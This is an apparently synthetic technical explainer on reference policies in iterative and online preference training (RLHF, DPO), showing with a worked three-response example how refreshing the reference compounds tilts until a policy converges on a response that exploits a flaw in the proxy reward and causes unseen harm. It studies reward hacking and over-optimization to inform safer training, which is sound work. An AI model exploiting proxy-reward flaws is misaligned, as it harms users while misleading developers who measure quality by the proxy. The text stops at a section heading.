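# Periodically Refreshed Reference Policies in Iterative and Online Preference Optimization

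## What a reference policy does in preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model so that people like its responses better. It follows pre-training on large amounts of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Researchers describe the model as a *policy*, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Most methods penalize this policy for moving away from a second, frozen policy, called the *reference policy* or anchor. In the classic arrangement, the reference throughout training is the *original checkpoint*, π0, which is the model before any preference training. Many iterative and online methods replace the reference with a more recent copy of the model as training goes on.

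### From preference pairs to a penalized objective

Preference data are comparisons in which labelers see a prompt with two responses, typically sampled from the fine-tuned model, and pick the better one. Most methods then assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x,y), and people prefer y1 to y2 with probability σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the scores differ by 1, about 73 percent of judgments favor the higher-scoring response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) fitted a separate network to such comparisons by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeler chose and y_l is the other one. The network's output is a *proxy reward*, a learned score that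 stands in for what people want.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π, measured in nats. It is zero only when the two policies agree. The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely a response is under the new policy than under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 this way. For some tasks they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence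 near a chosen value, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing.

This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and let

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z into the objective gives β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π*. Multiplying a policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizing is called an *exponential tilt*. It trades reward against prior probability at a fixed rate, so a response that is ten times rarer under the reference needs about 2.3β more reward to be equally likely. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, by a theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

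In practice, training only approaches the tilted reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that exact solution for a known reward and found that their policies were still well short of it after two million training episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### The same objective without a reward network

Z(x) runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They used the expression for the reward given above, r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both responses to a prompt share the same Z, which therefore cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

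−E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. Training uses no reward network and no sampling. Instead, β·log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, so the reward depends on the reference as well as the policy. When the policy starts equal to the reference, the log-ratios for both responses are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, regardless of how the starting model ranks the two responses.

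### Why departure carries a price

In an early paper, Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the output, it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic. The second reason matters most for safety. Labelers compared responses from the fine-tuned model, so the reward model learned to score that kind of response and has to extrapolate once the policy writes differently.

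Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, formalized this as a problem of distribution shift. The reward network parameters that best fit pairs drawn from the original checkpoint generally differ from those that best fit pairs drawn from a later policy, and the two typically coincide only at the first update. Unlimited labels on the original model's responses would not help, because the network cannot represent human judgment perfectly and fits best where it has data. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the error depends on the optimization itself, which determines the responses the network must score next. A penalty can keep the policy away from responses that the network scores inaccurately,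 but it does not make those scores more accurate.

The result is *over-optimization*: the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimized policies against the proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This curve rises, peaks and then falls. DPO has no explicit proxy reward, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

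Gao and colleagues also found that varying β did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much as early stopping would, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty protects the policy only by limiting how far it moves from the reference, so a method that lets the stopping point drift puts that protection at risk.

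Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, who dropped it for tasks where a rule checks the answer. In their own experiments on grade-school mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5 percent accuracy. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy fell to 1.9 percent without the penalty and rose to 55.5 percent with it. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty made almost no difference (72.4 percent with it, 72.9 without), and a smaller model did worse with it (44.2 percent, against 52.1 without). These results suggest that the penalty is worth using when the reward is easy to exploit, as learned preference rewards are.

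### Limiting the destination and limiting the step

A KL penalty can stabilize updates and reduce drift toward reward errors. These are different functions, but the literature often conflates them. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, credits the same term with both.

One function of a reference policy is to limit where training ends. With a fixed reference, the objective has a single optimum for each β, which is the exponential tilt of that reference. This optimum doesn't depend on the path the optimizer takes or how long it runs. A fixed policy used this way is a *regularization target*.

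The other job is to limit a single update. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of a new policy from responses that the previous policy produced, reweighted by their density ratios, and the estimate worsens as the two policies separate. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015, rests on a bound that *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates for language models:

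J(π) ≥ L_old(π) − C·max_x KL(π_old ‖ π).

J is the expected reward of the new policy, L_old is the estimate from old responses, and C is a constant. A small step keeps the last term small, so an improvement in the estimate is likely to be real. But the reward in this inequality is the training reward, so the bound protects the proxy score against a bad update, not true quality. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most RLHF work has used, replaces the constraint with clipping. Once a density ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. The policy that an update must stay near is called the *proximal center*. It moves after every batch, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total.

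Standard RLHF uses both a KL penalty toward the initial model, to limit reward hacking, and clipping toward the current policy, for stability. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They object to combining the two because the region that satisfies both limits shrinks as the current policy moves away from the initial one. The two functions also overlap in practice. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's pull toward a recent policy also slows divergence from the initial one, and that it seemed to produce less over-optimization than an explicit penalty did, though they did not know why.

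### What counts as a refresh

A *refresh* replaces the reference policy, wholly or partly, with a more recent policy during training. The period between two refreshes is a *round*. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used the supervised model as the reference in the first round and the model produced by that round as the reference in the second. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) tested two ways to refresh within a single DPO run. The hard form copies the current model into the reference every τ steps, with τ between 32 and 1,024 in one set of tests. The soft form mixes a fraction α of the current parameters into the reference at every step, and setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The experiments in *ARMOR* (2026) use the best model so far as the reference, so that the penalty discourages moves away from it.

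Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledged that a refresh relaxes the constraint on distance from the supervised model, which they considered harmless if quality improves. The earlier *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that the team considered starting each new run from the previous reinforcement-learning model and penalizing departure from that model too. But reinforcement learning was reducing the variety of the model's summaries, to the point where it strongly favored one stock opening, so the team went back to the supervised policy as both the starting point and the reference.

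Refreshing the reference policy shifts its role from regularization target toward proximal center. A reference refreshed only once in a long run still serves much of its purpose as a regularization target, but one refreshed at every batch serves only as a proximal center.

### One penalized step, worked out

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is ordinary, B is good, and C exploits a flaw in the proxy. The original checkpoint almost always gives A. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. C also does 100 units of harm, which is never observed during training. In this example, β = 1 and the reference is π0.

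| Response | π0 | Proxy reward | Harm | π0·exp(r) | After one step, π1 | Density ratio π1/π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.85 |
| B (good) | 0.099 | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.229 | 2.31 |
| C (exploits the proxy) | 0.001 | 2 | 100 | 0.0074 | 0.006 | 6.28 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 1.176, and dividing each entry by Z gives π1. The proxy could be wrong about C because labelers would hardly ever have judged it. Only about one in 500 pairs of responses sampled from π0 includes C.

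The penalty discourages putting all probability on C, which would give a reward of 2 but a divergence of log 1000, or 6.9 nats, for a total of −4.9. Staying at π0 gives a total of 0.101. The tilted policy has the highest total, 0.163, with an average reward of 0.241 and a divergence of 0.079 nats. Most of the probability that moved went to B, as the developers wanted. DPO would arrive at the same policy if its preference data matched these rewards, because the log density ratios of B and A differ by exactly 1, as their rewards do.

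Expected harm nevertheless rises from 0.10 to 0.63, because C is now six times as likely. C contributes only about 0.012 nats to the KL sum. KL is an average over the policy's responses, so a rare response can become several times as likely without changing the average much. Gao and colleagues made the general point that a well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

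With a fixed reference, further training with the same rewards and β would leave the policy at π1. Suppose the developers instead make π1 the new reference and keep everything else the same. The divergence from the reference drops from 0.079 nats to zero, so the penalty no longer counts the change already made, and C starts the next round at 0.006 instead of 0.001. C still has the highest proxy reward. What happens to the policy, and to the protection the penalty gave, if the developers keep repeating this step, each time making the latest policy the reference?

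## What can change between rounds: data, labels, starting weights and reference

In the worked example, the developers replaced only the reference policy. A team that trains in rounds usually samples new responses from the latest model, collects new judgments of them, and continues training from the current weights. Researchers call this "iterative" or "online" training, but readers can't tell from either term whether the team also replaced the reference policy.

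Papers also use "online" and "iterative" in incompatible ways, and none of the definitions discussed here mentions the reference policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, reserve "online" for training that can ask people for new judgments. By their definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, even though it samples new responses for every batch. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, classify methods by the source of the responses, which makes PPO on-policy. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), "iterative" means that the policy changes only after a large batch of comparisons, not after every pair. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes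 "iterated online RLHF" and acknowledges that the usage is unconventional, since the team trained a new model in each iteration.

### Four separate choices

Each round of preference training involves four choices:

- The *generator* is the policy that writes the responses for comparison. It can be the original checkpoint, the latest policy, several snapshots at once or an unrelated model.
- The *labeler* decides which response is better. It can be a group of people, a reward model, another language model or, in self-rewarding training, the model under training.
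- The *starting weights* are the parameters from which the round's gradient steps begin.
- The *reference policy* is the anchor in the penalty.

People most easily confuse the starting weights and the reference, because the same checkpoint often fills both roles. To see the difference in the three-response example, suppose a second round of DPO uses preferences that match the same rewards, keeps β = 1, and runs until the loss stops falling. The developers can start this round from π0 or π1, and can use either one as the reference. The "margin" below is the quantity inside the DPO loss, which is the implicit reward of B (the good response) minus that of A (the ordinary one).

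| Starting weights | Reference | Margin at the start of round 2 | Total shift in the log-odds of B over A, relative to π0, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | π0 | 0 | 1 |
| π1 | π0 | 1 | 1 |
| π0 | π1 | −1 | 2 |
| π1 | π1 | 0 | 2 |

The last column depends only on the reference. With π0 as the reference and π1 as the start, the margin already equals the true difference in reward. About 73 percent of the labels favor B and push the margin up, 27 percent favor A and push it down, and the two effects cancel. If π1 is also the reference, the margin starts at zero, even though π1 already favors B more than π0 does. Training on the same labels then raises B's probability relative to A's a second time.

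If a round runs to convergence, the starting weights affect only how far the policy has to move. In practice, rounds usually stop sooner, so a policy that continues from the previous round's weights may end closer to a fixed target than one that restarts.

### Fresh responses with a fixed reference

A method can sample responses from the latest policy while penalizing departure from a fixed earlier one. Xiong and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model, keeping π0 in the penalty throughout and using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. One run applied ordinary DPO to 77,000 stored comparisons. The other began with 25,000 of those and collected 52,000 more over three iterations, using responses from the policy as it improved. Both runs used the same number of labels and the same KL coefficient (0.1).

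The run with fresh responses averaged a reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for ordinary DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, it scored 2.46, compared with 1.71. The same reward model supplied both the training labels and these scores, so its errors would not show up in the scores. In a separate comparison by GPT-4 on 100 prompts, the run with fresh responses won 42, lost 13 and tied 45.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) scaled up this approach on Llama 3 8B, again for three iterations. The supervised model is the reference in every iteration, according to both the algorithm and the implementation notes. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with a baseline's, the supervised model won 10.2 percent of comparisons after a correction for length. A single pass of DPO raised this to 22.5 percent, and the iterative version raised it to 31.3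 percent. A moving reference cannot explain either this gain or the one Xiong and colleagues measured.

The name "iterative DPO" covers both methods that refresh the reference along with the data and methods that refresh only the data. Hoang Tran, Chris Glaze and Braden Hancock released a model in 2024 that they had trained with iterative DPO, taking each round's reference from the round before. Xiong and colleagues, who always use π0 as the reference, call this a notable difference from their own work. In their view, refreshing the reference makes the method resemble classic policy-gradient algorithms, which maximize reward without a KL penalty, whereas always using π0 keeps the penalized objective.

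A fixed reference can keep online DPO from finding a good policy for a very long time when β is small and the reference rarely produces the best response. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) constructed a case with two responses where, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces over ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best penalized value by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds of one comparison each. The algorithm samples from its own policy, which hardly ever tries the better response, so that response never appears in the labeled comparisons.

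Their remedy changes the data and the loss but not the reference. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference, and an extra term in the loss lowers the probability of the reference's responses. This encourages the policy to produce less familiar responses. The penalized objective is still defined relative to π0, and in the experiments Xie and colleagues used the supervised model as the reference for all three iterations. The final model scored 27.2 on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, against 24.9 for iterative DPO without the extra term. They caution that separate runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the 2.3-point gain is weak evidence that the term helps in practice.

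The generator can also advance in stages while the target stays fixed. Xiong and colleagues wanted samples from the exponential tilt of π0, which they could in principle obtain by sampling from π0 and rejecting most of the results. If the best response scores 1 above a typical one and β = 0.1, about one sample in 22,000 is accepted. They therefore used a series of tilts of π0, lowering β at each stage to strengthen the tilt, and applied rejection sampling to the previous stage's samples. With 11 stages, about 40 percent of samples are accepted at each stage. Each stage's β is defined relative to π0, not the previous stage, so the final distribution is still the tilt of π0 at β = 0.1.

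### New labels or the same labeler

New responses add human information only if people judge them. In the staged procedure just described, Xiong and colleagues took every label from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons. The resulting policy reached a reward of 2.59, close to the 2.67 of the run with new labels. They suggest that a reward model may generalize better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, so that its labels on new responses still help.

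That is encouraging for average quality but offers less protection against errors in the proxy. In the three-response example, C appears in about one pair in 80 when π1 generates the responses, up from one in 500 under π0. If people judge those pairs and notice that C exploits the proxy, the new comparisons can correct the reward model. If the old reward model labels them instead, C wins most of its comparisons and the new data reinforce the error.

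The Anthropic team's preference models (its term for reward models) became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. To correct this, the team used its best policies to generate responses, asked crowdworkers to compare them, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained new preference models. Because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's responses, the team deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

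The team trained two policies with identical settings but different data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons from the team's base dataset. The second used an equally large mixture, in which a third of the comparisons came from the iterated procedure and a third from best-of-several sampling. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement came from the data.

### Restarting and continuing

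Anthropic trained new policies in each iteration instead of continuing with the old ones. Xiong and colleagues also restarted from π0. Dong and colleagues continued from the last iteration's weights but kept π0 as the reference, which halved the training time with no loss of performance that they could see. Restarting and continuing use the same data in a different order, and with a fixed reference they have the same target policy.

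Unlike a fixed reference alone, restarting discards any weight changes that the current data and loss would not reproduce, such as the effects of an earlier, faulty reward model. A continued run may carry those effects forward, particularly on prompts that later rounds do not cover.

Restarting takes more compute, and fresh data is more expensive still. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) attributes the expense of iterative DPO to repeated generation and annotation. Refreshing the reference only requires copying the parameters. The main extra computation comes when developers use a stored dataset, because they can otherwise compute the reference's log-probabilities once and reuse them, but must recompute them after a refresh.

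### Schedules for refreshing the reference

The common schedules fit into one training loop and differ only in its last step:

```
policy ← π0;  reference ← π0
repeat:
    get a batch of labeled responses (stored or newly sampled)
    take one or more gradient steps on the penalized loss
    apply ONE of these rules:

      fixed         keep reference = π0
      hard copy     every τ gradient steps:
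                        reference ← policy
      soft average  after every gradient step:
                        reference ← α·policy + (1 − α)·reference
      each round    when the round's data run out:
                        reference ← policy
      on a stall    after k checks without improvement:
                        reference ← policy
      every batch   before sampling the next batch:
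                        reference ← policy
```

Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the hard copy and the soft average to stored preference data, so the reference changed while the responses and labels stayed the same. They argue that the policy and the reference can be averaged because both start from the same parameters.

The reference can lag the policy by very different amounts under the two rules. Under a hard copy with τ = 512, one of the better settings in their tests, the reference is on average about 256 steps old. Under a soft average with α = 0.6, also among the better settings, the average lag is (1 − α)/α, or two-thirds of a step. Even at α = 0.1, the share of the average that comes directly from π0 falls to 0.003 percent after 100 steps. At these settings, a soft average therefore moves away from the original checkpoint much sooner than a hard copy does, though it may sound more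 conservative. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes a version in the TRL software library that applies the average once every fixed number of steps. With 512 steps between updates, the same α = 0.6 produces a lag of hundreds of steps.

Refreshing the reference at each round ties the refresh schedule to the data. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) does this for models that handle both images and text, with training stages that run from easy to hard. The stated reason is that later stages contain difficult responses from other policies, and training on them could be unstable if the reference is far from the current policy. This schedule also fixes the number of refreshes in advance, whereas under a hard copy the number grows with the length of the run.

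One option is to refresh the reference when the training curve stalls. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why this might help. It proves that a basic policy-gradient method can drive the probability of the best response to nearly zero while the average reward rises. Progress then stops for a very long time, and a KL penalty toward the original model does not prevent this. In the paper's analysis, resetting the reference periodically, with a strong penalty between resets, avoids the problem. The paper's illustration resets every 100 steps instead of waiting for a stall.

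However, "best" in this theory means highest in training reward, so in the three-response example the best response is C. A run with a fixed reference also stalls when it reaches the optimum of its penalized objective. In that case the penalty is limiting the policy as intended, and a refresh triggered by the stall removes that limit just as it takes effect.

The most frequent refresh schedule resets the reference to the data-collecting policy at every batch. The gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) is zero when the two policies are equal, so an explicit KL penalty has no effect on the first gradient step after a refresh. It matters only if the developers take several steps on each batch.

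PPO's proximal center moves at every batch, but this alone does not refresh the reference, because the KL penalty can still use π0 as its reference.

### What is known about published pipelines

Anthropic's 2022 paper used a penalty for divergence from the initial policy, with a coefficient of 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. On the paper's scale, a difference of 0.1 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 52.5 percent of the time. The team thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With so small a coefficient, the policy can move very far from a fixed reference, so knowing which policy is the reference is not enough to judge how tightly a pipeline constrains the policy.

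Available accounts of Meta's Llama models describe the data better than the reference policy. Dong and colleagues describe Llama 2's training as an iterative pipeline that mixed PPO with fine-tuning on the best of several sampled responses. The pipeline varied the sampling temperature to get diverse pairs. They add that the data, models and training details behind Llama 2 and Claude are not fully accessible. They list the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model as trained with best-of-several fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, but this does not establish what the reference was at any stage.

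Dong and colleagues list the Allen Institute for AI's 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 as a product of ordinary DPO, which keeps the reference fixed. The institute's Olmo team uses no KL penalty in its rule-checked training, so there is no reference to refresh.

Refreshing is better documented in training for reasoning, where Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek's models and ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, as users of reference resets. They also analyze the methods behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models, which contain the reset implicitly. These methods fit log density ratios to rewards by minimizing a squared error, which for the current policy π_t has the form

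E[ ( r(x,y) − b(x) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) )² ].

Here b(x) is a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. If b(x) equals β·log Z(x), with Z computed from π_t, the error is zero exactly when π is the exponential tilt of π_t. Each iteration has the same target policy as a KL-penalized step with π_t as the reference. The method therefore has a reference policy that changes at every iteration, even though its loss has no separate KL term.

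The table sets the main methods against the four choices.

| Method | Generator | Labeler | Starting weights | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Stored responses | Stored labels | π0, single run | π0 |
| Trust-region DPO (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Stored responses | Stored labels | π0, single run | Copy every τ steps, or running average |
| Iterated online RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Several recent snapshots | Crowdworkers, then a new preference model each round | Restart from the initial model | Initial model |
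| Iterative DPO (Xiong and colleagues) | Latest policy and π0 | Fixed model in place of people | Restart from π0 | π0 |
| Iterative DPO (Dong and colleagues) | Latest policy | Fixed reward model | Last round's policy | π0 |
| Exploratory preference optimization (Xie and colleagues) | Latest policy and π0 | Fixed preference model | As in Dong and colleagues' pipeline | π0 |
| Policy optimization with resets (Huang and colleagues) | Latest policy | Fixed reward function | Last round's policy | Latest policy at each reset |

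## Why repeated penalized steps approach unpenalized maximization

If the developers keep making the latest policy the reference, C ends up with almost all the probability. After ten rounds it has 99.6 percent, even though every round applies the full KL penalty at β = 1. This happens because each round multiplies the policy by another exponential tilt, and the exponents add.

### k rounds equal one round with penalty β/k

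Let π_k be the policy after k rounds. Suppose that every round uses the same reward r and the same β, and that training reaches the exact solution of each round's penalized objective. The first round gives π1 ∝ π0·exp(r/β), where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that makes each prompt's probabilities sum to 1". The second round tilts π1 instead of π0:

π2 ∝ π1·exp(r/β) ∝ π0·exp(r/β)·exp(r/β) = π0·exp(2r/β).

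The first round's normalizing factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out when the second round renormalizes. Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, and by induction

π_k(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(k·r(x,y)/β).

This is also the exact solution of a single penalized problem, with the original checkpoint as the reference and β/k in place of β:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − (β/k)·KL(π ‖ π0).

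Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.01. Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence for reference resets in reinforcement learning. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which applies the same kind of tilt to diffusion models, notes that repeatedly updating the reference "can accumulate tilt".

In the three-response example, the formula gives these probabilities:

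| Rounds | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (exploits the proxy) | Average proxy reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.85 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 1.56 | 58.6 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 2.00 | 99.6 |

B, the response the developers wanted, gains probability for three rounds and then loses it to C. The change in each round looks small, since the new policy is never more than 0.19 nats from its reference. Strengthening the tilt raises the average proxy reward at a rate equal to the reward's variance under the current policy, which is never negative. With exact steps, developers who watch only the proxy score therefore see improvement in every round, even after B starts to decline.

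### How long rarity protects

C was rare under the original checkpoint, and a fixed reference turns that rarity into a lasting handicap. Refreshing wears the handicap down. If a response y* scores Δ more than a response y, then after k rounds

π_k(y*) / π_k(y) = [π0(y*) / π0(y)]·exp(k·Δ/β),

so y* overtakes y after (β/Δ)·log(π0(y)/π0(y*)) rounds. C starts out 99 times rarer than B and scores 1 more, which gives log 99, or 4.6 rounds. Rarity enters only through its logarithm. If C had been a million times rarer still, it would have overtaken B just 13.8 rounds later, and at β = 0.1 the extra delay would be 1.4 rounds.

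As k grows, probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those that the original checkpoint π0 can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, their probabilities keep the same ratios they had under π0. In the limit, π0 has no other effect on the policy.

### Changing the penalty

If round j uses its own coefficient β_j, the exponent becomes r·(1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + … + 1/β_k). The policy approaches the maximum if and only if this sum grows without limit.

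Suppose the developers start at β = 1 and double it every round. The sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, so C never gets past 3.2 percent. If they instead raise β by 1 each round, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. C still approaches 100 percent, but the policy needs 83 rounds to pass the point it would reach in five with β held at 1. When a schedule keeps the sum finite, the policy converges to the result of a single run with a fixed reference, which in the doubling case is a run with π0 as the reference and β = 0.5.

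### Changing the reward

If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent is the sum of all the rewards so far, divided by β. Every past reward counts as much as the latest one, so a reward model that the team has replaced still influences the policy.

Suppose the team notices the problem with C after three rounds and trains a new reward model that gives C a score of 0, the same as A. By then C has a probability of 0.123 and an accumulated score of 6. C keeps that score under the new reward, and B gains only 1 on it each round, so C needs six more rounds to fall below its starting probability of 0.001. With π0 as the reference, one exact round with the corrected reward would bring C down to 0.0009, because that round's target doesn't depend on the earlier mistake.

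A team can speed up the correction by giving C a strongly negative score, but only if it knows about C. Errors the team doesn't notice remain in the reference.

### Averaging the reference

A soft refresh moves the reference only a fraction α of the way toward the policy. To see what this does, suppose that the average is over log-probabilities instead of parameters, and that the policy reaches its exact target before each update. The policy's log-probabilities are then ahead of the reference's by r/β, apart from a constant, and the update passes on a fraction α of that lead:

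log π_ref,new = (1 − α)·log π_ref + α·log π + constant = log π_ref + α·r/β + constant.

After k updates, the reference is π0·exp(kα·r/β), renormalized. At α = 0.1, ten soft updates move it as far as one hard copy. Real implementations average parameters and often update the reference long before the policy has reached its target, so the reference will move at a different speed. Averaging slows the drift but doesn't limit it, because the averaging rule has no term that pulls the reference back toward π0.

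*KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) describes a related problem in control theory, where a controller adds random probing to its actions to learn how a system responds. The probing dies out if the current policy becomes the next reference, so the paper tempers the reference first, which means flattening its distribution. In a language model, raising the policy to a power α below 1 before each step would limit the total tilt to 1/(β(1 − α)), but it would also shrink the influence of π0 by the factor α every round. The policy would end up as a tilt of the uniform distribution over strings of text, most of which are gibberish, instead of a tilt of π0.

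### Methods that intend to reach the maximum

In reinforcement learning, a moving reference is usually meant to bring the policy closer to the unpenalized maximum. The general method is *mirror descent*, in which each step trades a linear gain against divergence from the current point. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that KL divergence is one of the divergences mirror descent allows. A penalized round with a fresh reference is therefore one step of mirror descent, with step size 1/β.

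In tasks with many successive actions, policy mirror descent replaces r with the action value Q, which is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the current policy. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, proved that the policies converge to an optimal one in any finite problem, for any constant step size, even if several policies are optimal. So the policy converges however large the constant β is, and β affects only how fast. With KL as the divergence, the error late in training is multiplied by about exp(−Δ/β) each round, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. In the example, B's probability likewise falls by a factor close to e, from 0.012 after nine rounds to 0.0045 after ten.

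*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from an idealized algorithm that maximizes the TRPO lower bound on expected reward at each iteration. The bound equals the true expected reward at the previous policy, so maximizing it cannot lower the expected reward. The paper calls this procedure "reminiscent of proximal gradient methods and mirror descent". The penalty recommended by the theory would make the steps very small, so the practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence per update. This looser constraint lets the policy move faster, and the method does not need the KL term to limit how far the policy eventually moves.

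Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, made the link to mirror descent exact. They wrote the TRPO update in closed form as π_{k+1} ∝ π_k·exp(ηA), where η is the step size and A is the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average. With exact updates, this sequence converges to the optimal policy, whereas steady improvement alone could level off at a worse one. Their formula measures KL from the new policy to the old, as RLHF does, while the original TRPO bound measures it from the old to the new. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* notes that the improvement guarantee holds either way.

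Neu and colleagues also compared moving and fixed references on a small grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the largest reward was the farthest from the start. They ran each method 20 times at each step size. At intermediate step sizes, the methods with a moving reference sometimes found the path to the largest reward. The method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed step size never found the best policy at any setting, and Neu and colleagues concluded that this combination is a bad choice.

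In the grid, the reward is the real objective, so a permanent pull toward the reference can only do harm. In preference training, the reward is a proxy, and the pull that kept the agent from the largest reward also keeps a language model away from C.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) also uses the current policy as the reference. MPO alternates two steps. It first reweights sampled actions in proportion to exp(Q/η), which is an exponential tilt of the current policy, with η chosen to keep the average divergence below a limit. It then trains the network to imitate the reweighted actions, and the result becomes the next reference.

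With exact steps, a hard limit per round, unlike a penalty, lets the policy reach the maximum in a finite number of rounds. Putting all the probability on C gives a KL divergence of −log π_k(C) nats from π_k. With a limit of 0.1 nats per round, the policy can do this as soon as π_k gives C 90.5 percent of the probability.

### Why averaging helps with some errors only

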